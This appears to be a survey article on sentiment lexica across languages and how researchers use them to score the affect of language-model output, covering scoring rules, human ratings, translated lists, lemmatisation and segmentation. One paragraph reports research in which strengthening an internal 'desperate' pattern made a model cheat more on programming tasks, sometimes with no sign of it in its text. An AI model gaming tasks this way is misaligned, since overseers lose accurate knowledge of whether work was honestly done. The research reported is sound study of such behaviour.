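# Sentiment lexica in several languages as a measure of affect in language-model output

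## What a sentiment lexicon is and how it produces a score

A sentiment lexicon is a list of words, each with a label or number for how positive or negative it is. To score a text, a program looks up each word in the list and averages the values it finds. Such lexica go back at least to the General Inquirer of 1966, and researchers have since applied them to product reviews, novels, tweets and news. Researchers now also apply them to language-model output, to measure how favourably it describes people, groups or topics.

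Trained classifiers usually judge a single text more accurately than lexica do. *Best Practices in the Creation and Use of Emotion Lexicons* (Mohammad, 2022) explains that people still use lexica because anyone can see which words produced a score, and because lexica need no training data and little programming. Saif Mohammad, of the National Research Council Canada (NRC), has built several of the most widely used lexica. Each entry in them records an association, which is looser than a meaning. *Dejected* means sad and people only associate *failure* with sadness, but a lexicon treats both as negative.

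### Three kinds of label

The simplest lexica sort words into two classes. Hu and Liu's list, which *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) describes along with a dozen others, holds about 6,800 English terms from customer reviews, each labelled positive or negative. A researcher can use such a list to count the positive and negative words per hundred in a text, with *good* and *magnificent* counting the same.

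Other lexica give each word a number for valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant it is. AFINN has hand-assigned scores for about 2,500 English terms. *DepecheMood++* (2018) lists SentiWordNet as having 117,000 automatically scored entries. Numerical scores let a researcher measure how strong the wording is as well as how often it is positive or negative.

A third group of lexica adds two more ratings to valence. Arousal is how intense a feeling is, from calm to excited, and dominance is how powerful or in control the thing named appears. *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) describes the largest of these lists, which scores 55,001 English words and phrases from -1 to 1 on each dimension. *Banquet* has higher valence than *funeral*, *nervous* higher arousal than *lazy*, and *fight* higher dominance than *delicate*. The extra ratings matter for descriptions of people. Valence alone would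 put a tyrant close to someone negligent because both are negative, but a tyrant is strong and someone negligent is passive.

These three dimensions come from work on the semantic differential, a technique that the psychologist Charles Osgood and colleagues set out in 1957. They asked people to rate words on scales between opposites such as good–bad, heavy–light and strong–weak, then applied factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated ratings. The three main dimensions were evaluation (good–bad), potency (strong–weak) and activity (active–passive). James Russell later found much the same structure in words for emotions, and the dimensions came to be called valence, dominance and arousal. Evaluation explained most of the variation in Osgood's ratings, which partly justifies the many lexica that record only that dimension.

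*Ousiometrics* (2021) found that valence, arousal and dominance are not independent of one another in the first version of the NRC list, which has about 20,000 words. It proposes replacing them with axes of power, danger and structure. Very positive and very negative words also tend to be high in arousal, so a model that describes politicians in more extreme terms will usually score higher on arousal too, and a researcher shouldn't count that as a second finding.

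The meaning of a word's score depends on the question its raters answered. For a widely used list of some 14,000 English words, Warriner and colleagues asked people to rate how they felt while reading each word; *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) reprints the instructions. For the NRC list, raters chose the answer that most English speakers would agree with. Mohammad had found in an earlier experiment that people agree more when asked about speakers in general than about their own reactions. Agreement on the newer NRC ratings is very high. When Mohammad split the raters of each word into random halves, the valence scores from the two halves correlated at 0.99. However, about 95% of those raters lived in the United States, so the figure measures consistency among mostly American raters.

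### The scoring rule

In the sentence "She is a brave but controversial minister", a lexicon might give *brave* +0.6 and *controversial* -0.4 and contain none of the other words. The two values sum to +0.2. The average depends on whether that sum is divided by the two scored words or by all seven words in the sentence.

Let N be the number of words in the text, K the number of those words that the lexicon contains, and V the sum of their values. The average value over the listed words is V/K, here 0.2/2 = +0.10. Averaging over all the words instead gives V/N, here 0.2/7, or about +0.03. V/N equals V/K multiplied by the coverage, K/N, which is the share of the text's words that the lexicon contains, here 2/7.

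Other reasonable rules give other answers for the same seven words:

| Rule | Arithmetic | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average over listed words | 0.2 / 2 | +0.10 |
| Average over all words | 0.2 / 7 | +0.03 |
| Average over listed words, after adding *minister* to the lexicon at 0 | 0.2 / 3 | +0.07 |
| Share of positive words minus share of negative words | 1/7 - 1/7 | 0 |

If the score is the average over listed words, one word can determine it. A 300-word answer whose only listed word is *brave* scores +0.6, as if the whole answer were positive. Averaged over all words, the same answer scores 0.002, and any text's score moves towards zero as the text gets longer or as more of its vocabulary falls outside the lexicon. Mohammad's guide to best practices describes both options and notes that ignoring unlisted words avoids assuming they are neutral. *Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions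 between the United States and China* (2024), which compares posts on Twitter and Weibo, divides by all words.

The assumption that 0 is neutral is questionable for the original NRC scores. These ran from 0 to 1, and the Twitter and Weibo study subtracted 0.5 from each so that 0 would be the middle. But raters had produced the scores by comparing small sets of words with one another, and *Practical and Ethical Considerations in the Effective use of Emotion and Sentiment* (Mohammad, 2020) warns that the mid-point of such a scale need not separate positive words from negative ones. The scores support only an ordering of the words. The assumption is better supported for the roughly 35,000 entries added in 2025, because their raters used a scale from -3 to 3 on which 0 explicitly meant no association with positive or negative feelings.

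Sorting words into classes by score requires another choice, which is where to set the cut-offs. On a 0-to-1 scale, Mohammad (2020) suggests counting words below 0.33 as negative and above 0.67 as positive, and mentions 0.2 and 0.8 as an acceptable alternative. On that scale *brave* becomes 0.8 and *controversial* 0.3. With the looser cut-offs, the sentence has one positive and one negative word. With the stricter pair it has neither, since *brave* is not above 0.8 and *controversial* is not below 0.2.

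A score of +0.10 therefore has little meaning on its own. It is useful when compared with another score produced by the same lexicon and rule. The minister example illustrates the arithmetic but not how well it works. Mohammad advises averaging over at least 100 texts and drawing no conclusions from a single sentence. When averaged over hundreds of texts at each point in time, lexicon scores tracked the trend in human labels with correlations above 0.95.

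### Tone, stance, regard and feeling

The average measures the tone of the words, and only approximately, because the rule takes each word in its most common sense and ignores negation and irony. People who publish such scores often also want to claim that the text favours the minister, that it makes her look good, or that the model likes her, but each of those claims needs its own argument.

Stance is whether a text is for, against or neutral towards a particular target. *Stance Detection* (2023) gives the example "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", which is cheerful in tone and hostile to Trump. "I'm voting for Joe Biden" has a clear stance but no sentiment words, so there would be nothing for a lexicon to score. A text can also take a stance on someone it never mentions, as when praise for Jeb Bush as the only sane Republican candidate counts against Donald Trump.

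Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, tested how well sentiment predicts stance. People labelled more than 4,000 tweets for both, on five targets including atheism, Hillary Clinton and the legalisation of abortion. The researchers then predicted stance from the human sentiment labels, which avoided errors from a lexicon. For each target, they matched "positive" to "favour" or "against", whichever worked better. These predictions had an average F-score (which combines precision and recall) of 53.1 out of 100, compared with 40.1 for always guessing the most common stance and 58.0 for a simple classifier trained on the stance labels. Accurate sentiment labels therefore helped, but left most of the gap to a perfect score. Sentiment and stance can even point in opposite directions, as with atheism, where *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) reports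 that 60% of the tweets were positive in sentiment but 63% opposed atheism.

Tone is sometimes a fair proxy for stance. A film review gives a verdict on the film, so its tone and stance are nearly the same. Something similar holds when a researcher collects only the adjectives that a model places directly beside a person's name, since the target is then fixed. Stańczak, Ray Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying gender bias towards politicians in cross-lingual language models*, use sentiment as a proxy for stance towards about 250,000 politicians, while acknowledging that the two differ. The proxy is still imperfect, because the words their models attached to politicians of both sexes included *dead*, which is unpleasant but expresses no opinion of the person.

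Regard is how well or badly a text makes a person or group look to others, whatever its tone. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) introduced the term in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* to study bias in generated text. In "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy", the sentiment is positive but the regard for XYZ is negative. In "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone", the sentiment is negative but the regard is positive. They had a language model, mainly GPT-2, complete openings such as "The woman worked as" and "The man was known for", and people rated a sample of the results for both sentiment and regard. The two human ratings correlated at 0.95 for openings about reputation and 0.70 for openings about occupation. When the human sentiment ratings were replaced with scores from VADER, a rule-based scorer built on a lexicon, the correlations with regard fell to 0.69 and 0.54.

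Sheng and colleagues attribute the gap to vocabulary. Descriptions of reputation use many adjectives that are clearly positive or negative, while sentences about jobs use neutral words for occupations that people rank very differently. This suggests that lexicon scores are more reliable for adjectives than for whole biographies. The scores can also understate bias, since a model may give one group the menial jobs in neutral language.

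A single score also cannot show that a text treats two parties differently. *Directed Social Regard* (Friedman, Wheelock and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "How can they do this to the children??", which a standard classifier would label negative, although the writer is against "they" and on the side of the children. The paper's system finds each target in a text and scores it on three axes: opposed or advocated, harmful or helpful, and victimised or aided. The paper uses "regard" to mean the writer's attitude, whereas Sheng and colleagues use it to mean the impression a text leaves of its subject.

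The remaining reading, that a score reveals a feeling in the model, is the hardest to support. Even for human writers, Mohammad recommends saying that the use of anger words grew by 20%, not that anger did. For models, there is now direct evidence that wording may not reflect internal state. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) used stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about 171 emotions to identify the pattern of internal activity that went with each. When researchers artificially strengthened the pattern for "desperate", the model cheated more on programming tasks that it could not honestly complete. In some cases its text showed no visible sign of emotion, so a lexicon would have found nothing unusual in it.

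Anthropic calls these patterns "functional emotions" because they influence behaviour, but doesn't take them as evidence that the model feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg, 2026) disputes the label, arguing that the patterns alter output without reorganising attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in animals. Averaging the sentiment of a model's words won't settle a question on which people who can inspect its internals disagree.

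### Where the words come from

The words to be scored may come from a sentence or from a masked language model's list of candidates. A masked model, such as BERT, learns by filling blanks in existing sentences. Given a blank beside a politician's name, it returns a ranked list of candidate words with a probability for each. The researcher averages the scores of these candidates, usually giving likelier words more weight. Suppose the list is *brave* (probability 0.4), *controversial* (0.3) and *former* (0.3), and the lexicon scores *brave* at +0.6 and *controversial* at -0.4 but lacks *former*. The weighted sum is 0.4 × 0.6 - 0.3 × 0.4 = +0.12. As with a sentence, the average depends on whether the denominator includes words missing from the lexicon. Dividing by 0.7, the total probability of the two words in the lexicon, gives +0.17, and counting *former* as neutral leaves +0.12.

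Most people now use chat models, which produce whole answers. Developers train these models first to predict human-written text and then to play a character, typically a helpful assistant. Their answers are closer to what a reader actually sees, but they are harder to score. An answer about a minister may also describe her opponents, a war and a flood. It may open by saying that the assistant is happy to help, and *happy* then counts towards the average. The assistant's trained politeness can raise the score of every person it describes. This does little harm when a researcher compares two ministers within one model, but a good deal when comparing two models.

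With either form, the steps are the same. A model produces words, a lexicon supplies their values, a rule turns the values into a score, and the researcher compares scores across people, languages or models. An error at any step can look like a difference in attitude. In Spanish, the example becomes "Es una ministra valiente pero controvertida". Lexica mostly list dictionary forms, so even if the Spanish lexicon gives the two adjectives the same values as the English one, it may list *controvertido* but not the feminine *controvertida*. In that case, unless the program first reduces words to their dictionary forms, only *valiente* matches, and the same description scores +0.60 in Spanish and +0.10 in English.

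## Getting a lexicon for each language

The missing *controvertida* is a small example of a larger problem. English has several large lexica with ratings from many people, but most languages have nothing comparable. Buechel, Rücker and Hahn (2020), in *Learning and Evaluating Emotion Lexicons for 91 Languages*, knew of only 15 languages with lexica that record valence, arousal and dominance, and some of these contain only a few hundred words. Scoring a model's output in Hindi or Hausa therefore requires either asking speakers to rate words or transferring scores from English. Each method introduces its own errors, which can later look like differences between languages.

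### Asking people

VADER, the scorer that tracked regard poorly in descriptions of jobs, uses a lexicon that people rated one item at a time. Hutto and Gilbert (2014) modelled their list on older English word lists and added emoticons, acronyms such as *LOL* and slang such as *meh*, for a total of over 9,000 candidates. Ten people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, rated each candidate from -4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive). Hutto and Gilbert kept just over 7,500 items, those with an average rating other than zero and a standard deviation, a measure of how much the raters disagreed, below 2.5. *Okay* has a score of 0.9, *good* 1.9, *great* 3.1 and *horrible* -2.5.

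Because this filter removes neutral words from VADER's list, they can't pull an average over listed words towards zero, as *minister* did in the earlier example and as near-neutral words in the NRC list do. The filter also removes words that raters disagree about. If five raters score a word 3 and the other five score it -2, the standard deviation is 2.5 and the filter removes the word. Political vocabulary probably includes many such words (*radical* is a plausible candidate), and a study of politicians may need them.

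Some people avoid the ends of a rating scale, others favour one part of it, and the same person may give a word different ratings on different days. *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance* (Mohammad, 2018) used comparisons instead, a method called best–worst scaling. Raters saw four words at a time and picked the one they associated most with happiness and positiveness and the one they associated least. If a rater picks A as most and D as least, A ranks above the other three words and D ranks below them, so only the order of B and C remains unknown.

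Mohammad arranged 20,007 words into 40,014 sets of four, with each word in eight different sets. At least six people judged each set, which gives at least 48 judgements per word. A word's score is the share of times raters chose it as best minus the share of times they chose it as worst. A word chosen as best in 30 of 48 judgements and as worst in 3 would score 30/48 - 3/48, or about 0.56, which becomes 0.78 when the scale from -1 to 1 is converted to one from 0 to 1. In the finished list, *love* scores 1.000 and *nightmare* 0.005.

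Comparisons gave more consistent results than scales. In the random-halves test, the valence scores from comparisons correlated at 0.95, against 0.91 for the scale ratings that Warriner and colleagues had collected for the same words. The gap was much wider for arousal (0.91 against 0.69) and dominance (0.91 against 0.77). But over the 13,915 words that both lists contain, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.81 for valence, 0.62 for arousal and only 0.33 for dominance. Mohammad suspects that Warriner's raters had trouble telling dominance from valence, since their ratings for the two correlated at 0.72. With so little agreement on dominance, a researcher can change a result about how powerful a model makes women sound by switching from one list to the other.

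The 2025 version of the NRC list mixes the two techniques. For the new entries, Mohammad returned to the scale from -3 to 3, collected nine ratings per term and averaged them. About 2% of the questions had known answers, and anyone who got more than a fifth of those wrong had all their ratings discarded. Mohammad then added the results to the older best–worst scores, all on a range from -1 to 1. A score of 0.5 on a new entry means that raters on average put the word halfway between slightly and moderately positive. On an old entry it means that raters chose the word as best far more often than as worst in groups of four. The list puts both kinds of score in one column, although their meanings are similar rather than identical.

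Among the human-rated sets that Buechel and colleagues collected, the largest outside English is the Spanish one from *Norms of valence and arousal for 14,031 Spanish words*, by Stadthagen-Gonzalez, Imbault and colleagues. Mandarin has ratings for 11,310 words, which *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) used alongside Warriner's English ratings. Other sets are much smaller, with 4,905 words in the largest Polish set, 4,299 in Dutch, 3,022 in Croatian and 1,034 in Greek. Czech had no large set of this kind until *SocioLex-CZ*, which covers 2,999 words. Valence runs from 1 to 9 in the English ratings and from -3 to 3 in the Mandarin ones, so a researcher has to convert the scales before combining ratings.

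Several of the smaller sets are adaptations of one English list, the Affective Norms for English Words (ANEW), which Margaret Bradley and Peter Lang published in 1999 with ratings for 1,034 words. Researchers translate the words and then ask local people to rate them again. In *Mexican Spanish adaptation for the Affective Norms for English Words (ANEW)*, the Mexican valence ratings correlated at 0.90 with the American ones, 0.92 with Portuguese ratings and 0.93 with those from Spain. The arousal correlations were lower, at 0.50 between Mexico and the United States and 0.59 between Mexico and Spain, even though Mexico and Spain share a language. So people in different countries mostly agree on which words are pleasant but agree much less on which are exciting. Every cheaper method of getting a lexicon depends on the agreement about pleasantness.

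### Translating an English list

With an English lexicon and a translation service, a researcher can translate each word and copy its score, assuming that a word like *sunshine* is as pleasant in the other language as in English. Mohammad (2018), in *The NRC Valence, Arousal, and Dominance (NRC-VAD) Lexicon*, offers versions of the first NRC list in over 100 languages, made with Google Translate in August 2022. Mohammad calls them markedly better than the 2018 translations, but warns that some may be wrong and others may be the English word respelled in another script.

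A respelled word does little harm, because nobody writes it and so it only lowers coverage. A wrong translation can do more harm, because it may be a common word. For example, a translation service given the English adjective *kind* without context might return the Spanish *tipo*, which means "kind" in the sense of "sort". The Spanish lexicon would then give *tipo* a very positive score. Spanish reporting on the economy often uses *tipo de interés* (interest rate) and *tipo de cambio* (exchange rate), so a model's answer about a finance minister would score as more positive whenever it mentioned interest rates. *Amable*, the correct translation, would be missing from the lexicon unless another English word supplied it.

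Translation can also give one word two scores, when two English entries with different scores translate to the same word in the target language. Whoever builds the lexicon then has to choose one score or average them.

Buechel and colleagues translated Warriner's list and compared the copied scores with native speakers' ratings. Averaged over all the languages for which they had human ratings, the correlation was 0.80 for valence, 0.61 for dominance and 0.52 for arousal. A translated list is therefore a usable measure of valence but a poor measure of arousal, or how intense a word is.

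Some researchers prefer copied scores to separate ratings for each language. *Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China* used the NRC list for Twitter and its translation for Weibo, partly because a word and its translation then have the same score. This removes the problem of two groups of raters using their scales differently, but it assumes that a word and its translation carry the same affect, which is one of the questions being studied. If Chinese speakers find a word harsher than Americans find its translation, the comparison still treats the two words as equally harsh.

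Researchers still use translated lists. Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026), in *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, took positive and negative words from the NRC list in 11 languages, including Hausa, Javanese and Sundanese, and used them to push a model's internal activity towards one sentiment or the other. They describe the list's valence scores as human-rated, but the raters were English speakers scoring English words. The same is true for any study that uses the NRC list in another language.

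### Graphs, Bibles and concepts

In 2014, Chen and Skiena published sentiment lexica for 136 languages without collecting any human ratings. According to Buechel and colleagues, Chen and Skiena built a multilingual graph of words and spread sentiment labels through it. Each word in such a graph is a point linked to its translations and synonyms. The process starts from seed words with known labels, for example *brave* at +1 and *angry* at -1. The program then gives each unlabelled word the average of its neighbours' values and repeats this step until the values settle.

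The Spanish word *bravo* shows how ambiguity can distort a score. It can mean brave, but it also describes a fierce bull or a rough sea, and in parts of Latin America it means angry. If *bravo* is linked to *brave* (+1), *valiente* (+1) and *angry* (-1), it gets their average, 1/3, a weakly positive score that fits none of its meanings. Each further link from a seed word can introduce more ambiguity, so scores for words several links away are less reliable than scores for its direct translations.

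Chen and Skiena's lists record only whether a word is positive or negative, and they cover only frequent words. They range from 12 to 4,653 entries. Most texts will contain none of the words on a 12-word list, so the total of 136 languages is a poor guide to how many a researcher could study.

UniSent, which Asgari and colleagues published in 2020, uses the Bible to transfer sentiment labels from English to other languages. Few texts exist in as many languages as the Bible, and its numbered verses show which passages correspond. Suppose the English list marks *wicked* as negative. A program finds the verses that contain *wicked*, looks in another language's Bible for a word that is common in the same verses and rare elsewhere, and marks that word as negative too. The method needs no dictionary or translation software, so it can be used for languages that have neither. UniSent covers more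 than a thousand languages.

Matching by verse can mislabel words, however. The name of a wicked king, for example, appears in verses about wickedness and can pick up the same label. Vocabulary is a more serious limit for studying politicians, because no Bible contains a word for *populist*, *technocratic* or *unelectable*.

BabelSenticNet, by Vilares and colleagues (2018), assigns scores to concepts. It starts from SenticNet, an English resource that gives each of several thousand concepts a polarity from -1 to 1, and transfers those values to other languages by linking concepts across them. In principle this solves the problem with *kind*, because the gentle sense and the "sort" sense are separate concepts with their own translations. But the ambiguity returns when somebody applies the list to a text, because a program that finds *bravo* must work out which concept the writer meant. If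 it can't, it has to average the scores of the possible concepts or use the most common one.

In their study of politicians, Stańczak and colleagues used all three resources for Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, and added lists made for each language separately. For Hindi they had only Chen and Skiena's list and two Hindi lexica. They then merged the lists for each language into one.

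### Translating, then predicting

Buechel and colleagues start from a translated list and also use word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program learns from the contexts in which each word occurs, so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. They took Warriner's English ratings for valence, arousal and dominance, and added scores for joy, anger, sadness, fear and disgust that an earlier model had derived from those ratings. Google's translation service gave one translation per word and cost 160 euros in total. Each translation received the English word's eight scores.

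Next they trained a small neural network for each language to predict a word's scores from its embedding, using the translated list as training data. They then ran the network over every word that had an embedding. If the English list lacks *earthquake*, for example, translation cannot supply the German *Erdbeben*, but the network can still score it because its embedding resembles those of words for other disasters. The resulting lexica cover 91 languages, and each has from about 100,000 to more than 2 million entries.

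The network also replaces the scores of the words it was trained on. In the invented example, *tipo* has a very positive copied score, but words with similar embeddings are mostly neutral, so the network will tend to predict a score closer to neutral. Across all the languages with human ratings, replacing copied scores with predicted ones raised the average correlation with those ratings from 0.80 to 0.87 for valence and from 0.52 to 0.65 for arousal.

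Those figures are for words in the training material. For words outside it, Buechel and colleagues compared their lexica with 26 human-rated datasets in 12 languages. The average correlation was 0.85 for valence, 0.74 for dominance and 0.65 for arousal. Valence correlations were high in Indonesian (0.84) and Croatian (0.81) as well as in Dutch (0.85), and lowest in Turkish and one of the German sets (0.75 in both).

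A lexicon's correlation with human ratings depends a good deal on the test words. The same Spanish lexicon correlated at 0.91 with the Spanish adaptation of ANEW and at 0.79 with the large list by Stadthagen-Gonzalez and colleagues. ANEW has many strongly pleasant and unpleasant words, which are easy to tell apart. The larger list samples the ordinary vocabulary, where most words are close to neutral and small errors change their order. Reported correlations for valence are often above 0.9 on sets like ANEW, but a researcher scoring everyday political adjectives should expect lower ones.

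People still agree with one another on valence more closely than the lexica agree with people. Two German studies that asked people for valence ratings correlated at 0.96 on the words they shared, while the predicted lexicon correlated at 0.81 with each. For Spanish the figures were 0.98 and about 0.91. The Chinese lexicon came close to the human level, correlating at 0.92 and 0.90 with two studies that correlated at 0.93 with each other, though on only 140 words. For arousal, the lexicon matched the human studies better than they matched each other in four cases out of six, but this reflects how little people agree on arousal more than the quality of the lexicon.

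The other 79 languages had no human ratings, so Buechel and colleagues checked the predicted scores against held-out translations. Valence correlated above 0.7 in 56 of the 91 languages, and results fell off faster in the last third. They consider this check a fairly reliable substitute for human ratings, because its results correlated with the results against human ratings at 0.64 on average across the eight variables. But for valence the correlation was 0.54, based on only 12 languages. A good result on this check is therefore weak evidence that a lexicon for a less-documented African language, for example, matches its speakers' judgement.

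These lists contain fewer usable words than their size suggests. Buechel and colleagues note that the entries include typing errors and fragments, which they leave users to filter out. Opposites such as *honest* and *dishonest* also occur in much the same contexts, so their embeddings can be similar, and a network that relies on embeddings may place them closer together than a speaker would.

### Asking a language model

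Since 2024, researchers have also had language models rate words, using a procedure copied from a psychology experiment. In *AI-generated estimates of familiarity, concreteness, valence and arousal*, Martínez, Conde and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o in Spanish how an expression makes a person feel, on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 9 (very positive), with three example words for each end. They sent a separate request for each of more than 100,000 words. They also averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, to get a finer score than a single whole number. For example, if the model gives 4 a probability of 0.52 and 3 a probability of 0.44, the weighted average is a little over 3.5 rather than 4.

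Martínez and colleagues compared GPT-4o's valence ratings with seven sets of human ratings in Spanish and found correlations between 0.73 and 0.95, with the lowest for children in Spain and students in Colombia. The model's ratings were closest to those of adults in Spain, although Spain has only a small share of the world's Spanish speakers. A Spanish lexicon made this way therefore mainly reflects usage in Spain.

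The same group later did this for German in *Updating the German Psycholinguistic Word Toolbox with AI-Generated Estimates* (Conde, Martínez and colleagues, 2026), collecting ratings for 167,000 words from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The model's valence ratings correlated above 0.75 with each of the human sets and above 0.8 with most, while the human sets all correlated above 0.8 with one another. An older list of 350,000 German words, which Köper and Schulte im Walde had made from embeddings and human ratings, did about as well on valence and slightly better on arousal. So in a language with good embeddings and a few thousand human ratings, the language model offered convenience more than accuracy, since it needs no further training and the prompt fits in a paragraph.

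When a language model rates words for a lexicon, the prompt can matter more than the choice of model. *Investigating the Effects of Valence, Arousal, Concreteness, and Humor* compared GPT-4's ratings with human ratings for words unique to Singapore English. Changing from a general prompt to a more specific one raised the correlation from 0.40 to 0.76 for valence and from 0.26 to 0.57 for arousal. A researcher who used only the general prompt and had no human ratings for comparison could not have detected the problem, because the ratings would have looked plausible.

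Less direct evidence comes from *From Monolingual to Bilingual* (Yuan, Qu and colleagues, 2025), which translated the ANEW words into Dutch and Chinese and asked two open models whether each word was positive or negative. Llama matched the English labels for 99% of the words in English, 87% in Chinese and 56% in Dutch. These figures don't measure accuracy, because the labels came from English speakers and the scoring counted an answer such as "joyful" as wrong when the label was "positive". Still, some answers look like mistakes. The other model, Qwen, called *probleem* ("problem") positive when prompted in Dutch. The researchers interpret this as sensitivity to the sounds of Dutch words. They may be right, but "positive" would still be a bad lexicon entry for *probleem*.

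Model-made ratings are also a problem when the text to be scored comes from a model, because the same blind spot can affect both. Suppose a model often describes women in politics as *ambiciosa* and rates *ambicioso* as clearly positive, while many Spanish speakers hear criticism in the word when somebody says it of a woman. The model's own ratings would then make these descriptions look flattering. Ratings from a different developer's model reduce the risk, though models trained on much the same web text may share the blind spot. Published norms such as Warriner's have also been online for years, so a model may agree with them partly because it memorized them.

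### How much of this is English

Counting lexica overstates the independent evidence, because most of them draw on a handful of English lists. Some reuse only the selection of words, and others also reuse the scores.

| Lexicon | Where the words came from | Where the scores came from |
|---|---|---|
| VADER | ANEW, the General Inquirer and a commercial list (LIWC) as models, plus slang and emoticons | New English raters |
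| NRC list, 2018 version | ANEW, the General Inquirer, Warriner's list and others | New English raters |
| NRC list in other languages | Translation of the 2018 list | Copied from English |
| Adaptations of ANEW | Translation of ANEW | New raters in each country |
| Buechel and colleagues' lists | Translation of Warriner's list, then all words with embeddings | Predicted from copied English scores |
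| Chen and Skiena's lists | Frequent words in a graph | Spread from English seed words |
| UniSent | Bible vocabulary | Projected from an English list |
| BabelSenticNet | Concepts from SenticNet | Copied from English |

Sharing a word list between lexica does limited harm. Every list that starts from ANEW covers the things that Bradley and Lang thought worth rating in 1999, and it misses words with no close English equivalent. Sharing scores is more serious, because agreement between the lexica then does little to confirm the scores. BabelSenticNet, UniSent and Chen and Skiena's list may all give the Spanish for *stubborn* a negative score. If all three took it from English, their agreement reflects only how English speakers rate *stubborn*. For Spanish, the human ratings by Stadthagen-Gonzalez and colleagues would be an independent check.

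The overlap also affects testing. Buechel and colleagues reserved the ANEW words for testing because so many languages have human ratings for them. That was sensible, but it means much of the evidence about lexica in other languages concerns the same thousand concepts.

### Matching words in the text to words in the list

A good lexicon is of little use if the program cannot find the text's words in it. This is a minor problem in English, but a Spanish adjective such as *controvertido* has four forms, for two genders and two numbers. Czech also adds endings for grammatical case, so *statečný* ("brave") can appear as *statečná*, *statečného*, *statečnou* and several other forms. A list of 2,999 Czech dictionary forms therefore matches far fewer words of running text than an English list of the same length.

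The usual remedy is to reduce each word in the text to its dictionary form, or lemma. This is especially important in a study of gender. If a French list has *beau* but not *belle*, it covers a smaller share of the words that describe women than of the words that describe men, and the averages for women are based on fewer words. Stańczak and colleagues give another reason for using lemmas. They looked for words that a model associates more with one gender, and without lemmas *belle* would be associated with women simply because French grammar requires the feminine form.

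Reducing words to lemmas can also change what they convey. The Spanish *acusado* ("accused") is a form of *acusar* ("to accuse"), and a program that treats it as a verb reduces it to *acusar*. The word then gets the same lexicon entry whether a minister has been accused or is accusing others. A careful researcher runs the lexicon's entries through the same program as the text, so that their forms match, and then checks the most common words for cases like this.

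Another remedy is to put the inflected forms in the list. Stadthagen-Gonzalez and colleagues included some conjugated verbs among their Spanish words and reported statistically significant but very small differences between forms, which supports giving a verb's forms the score of its lemma. Buechel and colleagues' lexica contain whatever forms occurred in the embeddings' training text, so *controvertida* can have its own entry, though its score may differ slightly from the masculine form's for no good reason.

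Lexica for languages that build long words have a similar gap. Buechel and colleagues mention Finnish, Turkish, Czech and German as languages where even the largest hand-made lists miss much of the emotional vocabulary. German can join *Korruption* and *Verdacht* ("suspicion") into *Korruptionsverdacht*, and writers coin such compounds so freely that no list will have them all. A program can split a compound and look up its parts, which works for *Korruptionsverdacht* but fails for compounds whose meaning doesn't follow from their parts.

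Chinese has almost no inflection, so lemmas hardly matter, but it doesn't put spaces between words. A program has to segment the text into words before looking them up. If it searched character by character, every mention of the United States, 美国, would count as positive, because the first character, 美, means "beautiful" on its own. Segmentation errors can also produce false positives. The phrase 不负责任 means "irresponsible", but a program that separates 不 ("not") from 负责任 ("responsible") finds a positive word in a criticism.

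A simple segmenter reads from left to right and always takes the longest dictionary word that matches. Given 研究生命起源 ("to study the origin of life"), it takes 研究生 ("graduate student") instead of 研究 ("to study"), which leaves a stray 命. Better programs use the surrounding words to choose. Even a correct segmentation can fail to match the lexicon if the program keeps as one word what the lexicon lists as two, so it helps to add the lexicon's entries to the segmenter's dictionary.

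Segmentation also changes the total number of words, which the Twitter and Weibo study used as the denominator of its scores. If one segmenter finds 20 words in a post and another finds 25, and both find the same scored words, the second score is a fifth lower. The lexicon also has to be in the same script as the text. Mainland China uses simplified characters and Taiwan uses traditional ones, and the NRC list has a separate translation for each.

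### Choosing a lexicon

A study of the words a model attaches to people needs scores only for the words the model produces, so it can use a smaller lexicon than these. If the model produces 500 adjectives in one language, best–worst scaling needs 1,000 sets of four, and Mohammad cites evidence that three judgements per set are enough. That is 3,000 judgements, or 300 each for ten speakers. This is modest work compared with running several models in seven languages, and the scores don't depend on English.

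Large lexica still make sense when the output is free text with an open vocabulary, or when nobody on the project can recruit speakers. The choice then depends mostly on what already exists for the language.

| What the language has | What to use | What to check or add |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings by its own speakers for thousands of words, as in Spanish, Mandarin, Dutch and Polish | The human ratings, with the text reduced to lemmas or segmented | Fill gaps with scores predicted from those ratings, or with a language model's ratings after checking them against the human ones. Report the share of filled-in words. |
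| A translated English list but few or no ratings, as with the NRC list in Hausa and Javanese | Scores that a network has re-predicted from embeddings, where the language has embeddings, and otherwise the translated list. Use valence and leave arousal out. | Have two speakers go through the words that occur most often in the output and correct wrong translations. |
| Neither, or only a few dozen entries from a graph or from Bible verses | New ratings by speakers for the words the model produced, using best–worst scaling | Use any existing list only to see whether clearly positive and negative words come out on the right side. |

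## Combining lexica that use different scales

Where a language has several lexica and none of them covers enough words, a researcher can merge them. The difficulty is that their labels take different forms. *Peppy* has a score of 0.65 in SenticNet and the label "positive" in Hu and Liu's list. Hoyle, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues (2019), in *Combining Sentiment Lexica with a Multi-View Variational Autoencoder*, merged six English lexica with four kinds of label:

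| Lexicon | Entries | Label for each word |
|---|---|---|
| SenticNet | 100,000 | One number from -1 to 1 |
| SentiWordNet | 14,107 | Two numbers from 0 to 1, for positive and negative strength |
| VADER | 7,489 | Ten people's ratings on a nine-point scale |
| Hu and Liu's list | 6,790 | Positive or negative |
| MPQA, a list drawn from newswire | 4,397 | Positive or negative |
| General Inquirer | 4,206 | Positive or negative |

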